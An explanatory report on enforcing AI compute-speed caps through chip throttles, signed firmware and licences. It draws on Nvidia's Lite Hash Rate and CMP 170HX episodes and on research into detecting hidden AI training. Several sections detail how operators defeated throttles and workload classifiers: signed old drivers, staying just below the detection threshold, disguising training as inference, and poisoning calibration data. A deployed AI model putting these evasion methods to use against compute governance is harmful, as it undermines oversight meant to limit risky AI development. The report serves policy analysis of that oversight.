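# Firmware and hardware throttles as a way to enforce limits on AI computing speed

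## What it takes for a chip to limit its own speed

A throttle keeps a computer chip below the speed it could otherwise reach. Most modern processors have one, because a chip running at full speed without enough cooling could damage itself. Makers also use throttles to sell one design at several prices, or to keep a product within export limits. Some writers on AI policy propose that governments set a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute and that the chips themselves enforce it, so that compliance would not depend on the honesty of the chips' owners.

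*Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, contains one of the most specific proposals. In its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre asks governments for two hard caps. The first limits the total computation that goes into a model's output, starting at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work). The second limits the speed of inference, which means running a trained model, to 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rate cap comes to about 100,000 of them. A system running at that rate would reach the total cap in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

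Aguirre aims to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he acknowledges in the chapter that computation is a crude proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The chapter describes how to engineer the "speed limit" in only a sentence or two, as a hardware-enforced list of which chips may connect to which, or "more sophisticated means". Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the capped rate as the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the previous one. For a model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the whole cluster, which no single chip can measure on its own.

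A cap in FLOP/s also needs to specify the number format. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s when they work with 16-bit numbers and at 2 × 10^21 when they run inference with 4-bit numbers. The same site therefore runs at 1.6 or 20 times the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the format. Aguirre leaves such details to a future technical standard.

### Three speeds and two phases

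The proposed cap limits arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s. A chip has two other speeds: memory bandwidth, the bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and interconnect bandwidth, the bytes per second it can exchange with other chips. For one Rubin GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work), Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 4-bit inference and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives 3.6 terabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth.

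Whether arithmetic speed or memory speed limits a chip depends on the work. A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute bound, meaning limited by arithmetic speed, and decode as memory bound, meaning limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. During prefill, the chip applies each weight it fetches (one of the model's stored numbers) to every token of the prompt, but during decode it has to fetch the weight again for each new token.

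Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, make this precise with the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is peak arithmetic speed, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte fetched. The two limits are equal when I = P/B, which for Rubin is about 2,270 operations per byte. Decode for a single user with 4-bit weights performs about 4 operations per byte, because each half-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. By this formula, the chip runs at less than 0.2 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. A throttle that cut that peak to a hundredth would leave the user's decode speed unchanged but slow prefill by up to a hundredfold.

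Operators usually batch requests, however, so that one fetch of the weights serves many users. Under the same hundredfold cut, a batch of about six would reach the arithmetic limit. A limit on FLOP/s therefore slows bulk service well before it slows a single fast stream. Batching doesn't completely remove the memory bottleneck, because the chip must re-read a separate store of intermediate results for every user at every token. Measurements in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) fit the formula. On the accelerator it examined, raising the clock above about 400 MHz did not reduce decode time, while prefill time depended strongly on the clock. The same difference explains how the H20, an Nvidia export chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, could be good at inference.

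Interconnect matters because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory. Ma and Patterson point out that decode sends small, frequent messages, so the delay on each link matters more than its bandwidth. A cap on link bandwidth would presumably slow training more than decode.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that memory and interconnect matter but still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the legal trigger, because the other measures are complex and variable. That seems right for deciding who must report to a regulator. The argument is weaker for a throttle, because capping the wrong speed might not slow the targeted work.

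### Fuses and signed firmware

To limit its own speed, a chip needs somewhere to store the limit, circuitry to enforce it and, in many designs, a meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and link traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware interfaces expose them, so they are a weak defence against a hostile owner. The strength of a limit depends largely on who can rewrite it or bypass the circuitry that enforces it.

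A speed limit is hardest to change when it is set in the silicon itself. A fuse is a one-time setting burned into the chip. According to *Secure Boot*, Nvidia's guide for its Jetson computing modules, a fuse bit that has changed from 0 to 1 can never change back, so a stored value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4. Even the maker cannot undo it. An owner who wants the speed back has to alter the chip physically or find a way to get the chip to ignore the fuse. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), describes opening a modern chip package to probe its insides as difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Aguirre wants caps that governments can adjust, but burned bits cannot be reset if a cap is lowered one year and raised the next.

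Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip or card and sets clocks, voltages and features. It is easier to revise than the silicon because the maker can change it after sale. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggests that firmware updates could carry early versions of on-chip controls to exported chips, and Aguirre's appendixes also allow firmware to come first and new silicon later. Whether the owner can change the firmware too depends on whether the chip requires it to carry the maker's signature.

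The maker holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes, and signs that hash with the private key. Fuses inside the chip hold a hash of the public key. When the chip powers on, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory. This code checks that the public key supplied with the firmware matches the fused hash, then uses the key to check the signature. It runs the firmware only if both checks pass. Each piece of firmware checks the next in the same way. Nvidia calls this sequence on its BlueField network processors a "chain of trust".

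The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how firmware is verified at startup on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100 and its successor, the B200. A security processor starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host computer. The driver, the host software that operates the GPU, then gives the security processor the location and signature of the next program. The security processor verifies and starts that program, which verifies and loads the firmware that manages the GPU. The owner's computer therefore delivers the firmware but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

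A signature proves only that the signer had the private key. Anyone with a copy of the key can write firmware without the limit and sign it, and every chip that uses that key to check firmware will accept it. The attack is reusable because once it works on one of these chips, it works on the rest with almost no extra work.

*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists key leaks at computer manufacturers in 2022, 2023 and 2025. In the 2023 case, a ransomware group released files stolen from the motherboard maker MSI. The files contained firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys to Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check, for 116, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Kaspersky's *MSI leak* explains that the write-once memory that stops an attacker from replacing a Boot Guard key also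 stops the manufacturer from revoking it. Attackers don't always need a leak to get a key. Matrosov and Pagani recount how Google researchers found that AMD processors protected their internal updates with an example key from a published US standard, which AMD had reused across several generations.

These failures come from the PC industry, where keys pass between many suppliers. A chip designer that signs all its own firmware has fewer copies of its keys to lose. It can also plan for losing one. Nvidia's Jetson Thor modules, for example, accept 16 keys, 15 of which can be revoked. But a key has to be revoked on each device, and an owner who wants the limit gone has no reason to cooperate. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia typically ships the H100's management firmware with its driver, so an owner could also avoid the limit by continuing to use a signed release that predates it, unless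 the chip rejects outdated versions.

### Drivers, power controllers and licences

A limit in the driver is much weaker, because the driver runs on a computer that the owner administers. The owner can remove the limit by having a programmer alter the driver or by installing an older version, and an altered driver is easy to share. Gu and colleagues report that administrators can also bypass the driver and reach the registers that hold the GPU's settings when an H100 is in its normal mode. The H100 also has a confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the machine's operator. In that mode, 99.78 percent of the register locations that the team read returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia does not document what most registers do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of the exposed ones hold a speed setting.

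GPUs also have controllers that read temperature or current sensors and lower the clock or voltage when a reading gets too high. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that on earlier Nvidia GPUs, signed start-up code verifies firmware before loading it onto the power-management controller. The maker's key therefore protects the controller's firmware but not the sensors. An owner with some skill in electronics can change what a sensor on the circuit board measures, but has to repeat the work on every card. A power limit also caps only watts, so a program can perform more operations within the same limit by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

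A chip with a renewable licence runs at full speed only while it holds a current signed permission. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. Whoever holds the licence-signing key can extend or withhold permission. An owner who ignores updates ends up with a slow chip, whereas under an ordinary firmware limit, ignoring updates might keep the chip fast. To get around the limit, the owner needs the issuer's key, a way to bypass the licence-checking code, or a way to interfere with the clock or meter that determines when a licence runs out. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, still list protection against well-resourced tampering as an open problem.

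### Four tests for a speed limit

Whether a limit holds depends on the attacker, who may be the chip's owner. Gu and colleagues describe a security model for the H100 that excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and CNAS warns that existing chip security is not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A data-centre operator can work on a chip for months, so what matters is how much effort it takes to defeat the limit once and then to repeat this on other chips. A regulator may tolerate a modification that takes an hour of skilled labour per card, but a file that unlocks a million cards would be a much more serious problem.

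Even an enforced limit can restrict the wrong thing. Some throttles rely on workload detection and slow the chip only when it appears to be running a particular kind of program, as Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining did. Programmers can try to avoid these throttles by disguising their programs. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested them systematically against deliberate evasion. A workload-agnostic throttle restricts a physical resource whatever program is running, so disguising the program does not help, but legitimate work slows down too. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, 2026) covers throttles on such resources, including the chip's cache.

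A speed limit on each chip doesn't limit the combined speed of all the chips an operator can use, linked or not, because the operator can buy more. If the speed of every Rubin GPU were halved, a buyer would need 4,000 of them instead of 2,000 to reach 10^20 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Limiting the total requires either restricting connections or adding up work across chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches the second approach, in which each chip logs its own operations and the cluster pools the logs. The logs must also account for data arriving from outside, which could hide the results of earlier computation. Even perfect accounting would leave a gap in Aguirre's rule, which adds up only the computation behind a given output, so an operator could comply while running ten independent systems, each just under the cap.

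Finally, customers have to be willing to buy chips that limit their own speed. Aguirre points to precedents: Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM sell data-centre capacity that customers unlock later. Owners accept those arrangements because they benefit from them or agreed to them as terms of the purchase. A speed limit would serve a government, possibly a foreign one. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, since many states will refuse to give anyone that leverage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government might permit sales it would otherwise forbid if it could verify how the chips are used. They add that it might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing existing export controls.

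## Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card that detected when it was being used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and dropped to about half speed. This limiter is a well-documented throttle based on workload detection, though it had nothing to do with AI. Nvidia revised it, miners bypassed it in stages, and Nvidia abandoned it in October 2022.

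### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Until September 2022, Ethereum paid new coins to miners whose computers won a guessing contest. Each guess meant computing a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that firmware signatures use. A miner's income therefore depended on the hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Graphics cards were good at this work. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists 98 MH/s for an RTX 3080, one of Nvidia's gaming cards. Miners bought so many of these cards that gamers struggled to find any.

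Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, describes the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. The driver for the new RTX 3060 would "detect specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Nvidia wanted miners to buy its new CMP cards instead, which have no display outputs (one of them, the CMP 170HX, had its own arithmetic limit). In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, the hardware journalist Ryan Smith (2021) also points to commercial motives. Dedicated mining cards fetched higher prices, and keeping gaming cards out of mining farms would prevent a repeat of the 2018 glut of used cards when the boom ended.

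Nvidia was confident that the limiter would hold. Its spokesman Brian Del Rizzo wrote on Twitter that a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)" prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

Nvidia released few details of how the limiter recognised mining. Smith considers Ethereum mining easy to recognise because its speed depends on memory bandwidth and, unlike games and most other programs, it reads memory almost entirely at random addresses. HotHardware's *Watch NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Nerfing In Real-Time* describes a video by the YouTuber CryptoLeo in which the card's hash rate falls over time from about 41.5 MH/s to about 26 MH/s. CryptoLeo had not installed an RTX 3060 driver, so HotHardware concluded that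 the detection was in the card's firmware. But an older Nvidia card was mining in the same computer, so some Nvidia driver was presumably running, and later events suggest that the limiter depended heavily on the driver.

### A signed driver switches the limiter off

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By 15 March, owners could mine at full speed with driver 470.05, which Nvidia had released to developers and Windows testers. Bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) describes tests in which one card's hash rate rose from 21.7 MH/s to over 41 MH/s. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but HotHardware easily found copies elsewhere.

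The handshake did not block driver 470.05. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card relied on signature checks, and the driver had a genuine Nvidia signature. The driver also had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it indefinitely.

Some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked, which limited the damage. One checked the width of the link between card and computer (miners often attach many cards to one machine over narrow links). In a computer with several RTX 3060s, only the primary card ran at full speed. The driver was also for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, so small miners gained the most. Smith estimated the profit from an unthrottled RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, which would have repaid the card's $329 list price in a little over two months.

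In May 2021 Nvidia released a revised limiter and extended it to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Their firmware worked only with drivers numbered 466.71 or higher, so owners could not go back to a signed driver that predated the limit. A simple comparison of version numbers would still have allowed driver 470.05, and Nvidia did not publish how it dealt with that. The revision did not change cards that Nvidia had already sold. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling promised that the reduced rate would apply only to newly made cards with a "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, label.

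### Mining programs recover the lost speed

The next bypass came from developers of mining software. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021), dated 15 August, reported that a new version of NBMiner raised these cards from 50 percent of their full hash rate to 68–70 percent. NBMiner was the first public program to do so, though private mining groups had already claimed to have their own.

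NBMiner stayed just below the point at which the limiter reacted, by default aiming for 68 percent of the card's full rate. NebuTech's release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*, explain that users could set a higher target, but that this made the card more likely to lock and fall to a much lower rate. NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.6* raised the default to 74 percent and added automatic adjustment after a lock. In early tests reported by Wccftech, an RTX 3060 Ti reached 40 MH/s, two-thirds of its full rate, while an RTX 3080 Ti reached 65 MH/s, a little over half. Other miners left the Ethereum limit in place and used the spare capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

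On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported the next day. *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* (Mann) gives NiceHash's own figure for a limited 10 GB RTX 3080 as 98 MH/s, the same as AnandTech's figure for the original unlimited card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites an independent test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, up from 85–88 with earlier methods. The unlock worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm. NiceHash kept its method secret, but it distributed the unlock as part of its mining program, so the unlock probably also worked by avoiding recognition.

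By then Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter on two cards launched in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. This version did not last long either. On 19 May NiceHash announced that its software could reach 90 percent of the full rate on both cards. *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the resulting speeds as about 30 MH/s for the RTX 3050 and 104 MH/s for the RTX 3080.

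### The Lapsus$ breach and the end of the limiter

A few months before the NiceHash unlock, the hacking group Lapsus$ tried to profit from the limiter. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reported on 28 February that the group had stolen around a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, the group compiled a driver without the mining limit and offered it for $10, then raised the price to $1 million.

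In a message reproduced by Sophos, Lapsus$ also threatened to publish files on Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the limiter from all its 30-series cards through a firmware update. The group later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source as well, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*. Nvidia had agreed to neither demand when SemiAnalysis wrote about the breach in early March. The company told Forkast and other outlets that it expected no disruption to its business.

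It is unclear whether the $10 driver worked. After the apparent arrest of the group's members, PC Gamer wrote that they seemed not to have published a bypass. Stolen source code alone is not enough to produce a driver with a valid signature, but an attacker can use it to learn exactly what a detector looks for. SemiAnalysis says the group also claimed to have details of Falcon, Nvidia's control and security processor.

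The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining, a change known as the Merge. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia removed the limit about a month later in driver 522.25, without saying so in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test of an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, in which the new driver raised the rate from 75 MH/s to over 103. As in March 2021, a signed driver was enough to switch the limit off. If a legal speed limit worked the same way, anyone able to issue a signed driver, or to force the maker to issue one, could end the limit on cards already in use.

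### What the delay was worth

| Limiter | What defeated it | Type of failure | Time from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, February 2021 | Driver 470.05: full speed on the primary card | Maker's mistake | 18 days |
| Revised, May 2021 | NBMiner: about 70 percent of full speed | Program altered to avoid recognition | About 3 months |
| Revised, May 2021 | Lapsus$ driver: offered for sale, effect unconfirmed | Theft | About 9 months |
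| Revised, May 2021 | NiceHash: full speed | Probably an altered program | Nearly 12 months |
| Third version, early 2022 | NiceHash: 90 percent of full speed | Probably an altered program | Under 5 months |

The revised limiter did cost miners money. If someone had bought a limited card at the end of May 2021 and switched to each new program on the day it came out, the card would have mined Ethereum at 50 percent of its full rate until mid-August, about 70 percent until 7 May 2022, and full speed until the Merge. Although Nvidia had set the limiter at half speed, the card would have produced about three-quarters as much as an unlimited card over the whole period.

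There is little sign that this loss got more cards to gamers. TechPowerUp credits the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the Merge with ending the shortage, and The Block noted that card prices had already been falling for months when NiceHash announced its unlock. But none of these reports measured how many cards the limiter diverted from miners, so it may have had a modest effect that the boom hid.

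A similar delay could be more useful for AI chips. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia's product cycle as two years long, so a limit that held for one year would cover half of a chip's time as the newest model. But the table shows only when bypasses became public. Mining programs spread because their developers wanted users, whereas an AI company or government that found a bypass would have strong reasons to keep it secret, as the private mining groups apparently did.

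### Missed and false detections

A workload detector measures something about a running program and compares it with a threshold. With a strict threshold, the detector misses some of the programs it is meant to catch, and loosening the threshold makes it flag other programs by mistake. A better detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its designer still has to trade one kind off against the other.

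Nvidia aimed the limiter narrowly at Ethereum mining. Smith never saw the RTX 3060's limiter slow anything else, so false detections seem to have been rare, but it missed other kinds of mining. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card mined several other coins at full speed, with profits of about $6.50 a day on two of them. The same article explains that Nvidia could not simply target all mining because machine learning and cryptography can look similar to a detector. A broader limiter might have slowed AI work on gaming cards.

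The owner can also rewrite the program every day to disguise it. Once a card is on sale, its maker can improve the detector only through an update that the owner has to install, or in the next batch of cards. A throttle helps the owner test each disguise, because the chip slows down if the disguise fails. NBMiner's automatic adjustment relied on this feedback. A monitor that silently reports to a regulator gives the owner much less feedback.

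Disguising a program usually slows it down. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on hardware performance counters, which record events inside a processor. They concede that a miner could evade it by mixing in other operations, but this would reduce the hash rate and so the profit. An owner gains from a disguise whenever the disguised program runs faster than the throttled one. NBMiner was worth using because it ran at 70 percent of full speed, compared with 50 percent under the throttle. A harsher throttle therefore makes slower disguises worthwhile. A disguise that lost two-thirds of a chip's speed would be pointless against a throttle to half speed, but very attractive against a throttle to 1 percent.

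### Recognising AI workloads

Nvidia may already have shipped a limiter that detects AI work. In early 2025 a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell reported that the RTX 5090D, a gaming card made for China under US export rules, locks about three seconds after it detects AI inference or cryptocurrency mining. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays the report and adds that generative AI is apparently unaffected. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single forum post, and the exception for generative AI is odd because running a generative model is itself inference.

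Research on recognising AI workloads is much better documented, though most of it concerns detecting training rather than slowing it. As of 2024, it had hardly dealt with evasion. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cited classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but warned that the results might not carry over to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed resistance to deliberate gaming as an unsolved problem. Ansari noted a lack of systematic tests in April 2026, and several have appeared since.

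Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to detect them. The 20 families of disguise included lowering the clock speed, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference.

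The classifier caught every disguise it had seen in training. New disguises are a more realistic test, because a real evader would not send samples to the regulator. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time, the classifier averaged 92.2 percent. It did best on training runs spread over several GPUs (at least 99.6 percent) and worst when the evader knew how the previous classifier worked (43–87 percent). One such evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training run and paused the run whenever the copy began to detect it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to stealing the classifier from the government. With a throttle, though, the owner would already have the detector on the chip and could learn from its responses without stealing anything.

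They argue that evaders face a physical limit, since training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference. That makes training harder to pass off as inference, but power readings don't measure how much text is processed. Unless someone checked, an operator could claim that the extra energy went into serving three times as many users.

Even a small error rate would be a problem for a throttle. The classifier recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. At those rates, if 10 chips in a group of 1,000 were training, the classifier would flag about 10 chips that were training and 30 that were not. A regulator could investigate the 40 alarms and clear the innocent operators, but an automatic throttle would slow all 40 chips at once.

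Rahman and Tajdari's results also depend on readings that an operator who controls the software could forge, so Rahman and Tajdari propose protected hardware to read and sign the data. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by timing computations and memory accesses, which can reveal patterns of use even when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

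An inspector could also attach a sensor outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Much of the signal came from a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, the training step that changes the model's weights.

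Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to only a fraction of the weights, and detection fell to 48–88 percent depending on the model. An extra rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent, but they added the rule to deal with this disguise, so the result is weaker evidence that new ones would be detected. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If they escaped detection, some would therefore be worth using to avoid a throttle to half speed, and all would be worth using to avoid a throttle to 1 percent.

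In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that, on unfamiliar work, a classifier that misses less training can raise far more false alarms. He applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The first, trained on disguised examples, caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every sample of prefill as training. The second, trained only on undisguised work, mislabelled 2.4 percent of prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. A throttle using the first classifier would have slowed ordinary users whenever the model processed their prompts.

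Kimpson proposes checking the current against recordings of permitted work instead, so that anything unfamiliar raises an alarm. In his tests, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the tests used one small model on one GPU, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. An operator could also corrupt the recordings. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the training runs. The method also can't distinguish training from other undeclared work. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time, so a throttle built this way would slow every new program until somebody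 approved it.

A meter for a whole data centre would be harder to fool by disguising individual chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham modelled the power used by large training runs, in which many chips alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second. They conclude that an outside meter can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive, but have not yet tested this on a real data centre. Their *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power to set an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place, without trying to identify the type of work.

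Most of this research addresses the wrong distinction for a cap on inference speed like Aguirre's, because the operator in these tests is hiding training, often as inference. An operator under such a cap would want to hide inference as something else, which none of the three GPU experiments from 2026 tested. Ansari also expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. A throttle that works without detection, such as the Princeton design for slowing AI inside the memory system, would not need to classify workloads.

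## The CMP 170HX, a mining card with slowed arithmetic

In September 2021 Nvidia launched a mining card, the CMP 170HX, built on the same chip as the A100, its flagship data-centre GPU at the time. Nvidia slowed several kinds of arithmetic on the card to about 3 percent of their normal speed, apparently to stop people using it as a cheap A100. The throttle slowed the same instructions whatever program used them, unlike the limiter on gaming cards, which tried to recognise mining programs. Owners first got around the throttle by compiling software to use other instructions, and in 2026 hackers removed most of the limits.

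### Which instructions Nvidia slowed

Ethereum mining needs fast memory and integer arithmetic, so Nvidia had to leave both largely intact. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* describes an early card that reached about 165 MH/s, compared with 98 MH/s for an RTX 3080 without a mining limiter.

AI and scientific programs depend more on floating-point arithmetic, especially the fused multiply-add (FMA), a single instruction that computes a × b + c. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is a long series of multiply-adds.

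niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review from October 2023 by a programmer who bought the card for physics simulations, gives measured speeds for each type of instruction. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, calculates what the card's 4,480 active cores should achieve without a throttle. The table combines the two. Its unthrottled figures for separate instructions are half those for FMA, because an FMA counts as two operations. The integer figure is the A100's speed, scaled down to the number of active cores.

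| Type of work | Unthrottled | Measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit FMA | 12.6 trillion FLOP/s | 0.39 | 3% |
| 32-bit separate multiply and add | 6.3 trillion FLOP/s | 6.3 | 100% |
| 64-bit FMA | 6.3 trillion FLOP/s | 0.18 | 3% |
| 64-bit separate multiply and add | 3.2 trillion FLOP/s | 0.09 | 3% |
| 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores | 50.5 trillion FLOP/s | 42 | 83% |
| 32-bit integer arithmetic | 13 trillion operations/s | 12.5 | 96% |
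| Memory bandwidth | 1,493 GB/s | 1,355 | 91% |

Nvidia seems to have slowed the tensor cores as well. These are separate units for multiplying matrices, and they do most of the arithmetic when an A100 runs AI. Xing found that 16-bit arithmetic reached only about 6.3 trillion FLOP/s in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and suspected that PyTorch handled the numbers differently from the other benchmarks. Later evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that the tensor cores ran at one thirty-second of their normal speed, as the 32-bit FMA did. The September 2026 talk *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) put the card's full speed at 200 trillion FLOP/s, and one thirty-second of that is 6.25 trillion.

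Nvidia restricted the card's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic. The card has 8 or 10 GB of memory, compared with 40 or 80 GB on the A100. It exchanges data with its host computer at only 0.85 GB/s and has no direct link to other GPUs.

### Avoiding the slowed instructions

A program can compute a × b + c without an FMA by multiplying first and then adding. That takes two instructions instead of one, but on this card each ran 32 times faster than the FMA. niconiconi tried this with FluidX3D, a fluid simulator. Changing two lines of code raised its speed from 2,276 to 7,681 million cell updates per second, 90 percent of the speed of an A100.

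The gain was so large because avoiding FMA moved FluidX3D from the card's arithmetic limit to its memory limit, which Nvidia had not throttled. Under the roofline model, arithmetic with FMA was the bottleneck for any program that performed more than about 0.3 operations per byte fetched from memory. Without FMA, that threshold rose to about 4.6, and FluidX3D performs about 1.7. A simulation of electromagnetic fields performs only 0.25, so it ran at nearly full memory speed without any changes.

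When a program can do the same job in several ways, the fastest one that remains determines how much a throttle slows it:

effective speed = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Each r is the speed at which one route completes the job after throttling. For 32-bit arithmetic, the two routes ran at 0.39 and 6.3 trillion FLOP/s, so a program could still reach 50 percent of full speed despite a throttle to 3 percent. For 16-bit matrix multiplication, a program could use the ordinary cores instead of the tensor cores and get 42 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of full speed, instead of about 6 trillion. The limit held only for 64-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia had slowed both routes. Avoiding FMA there halved the speed, and Xing knew of no way to restore full speed.

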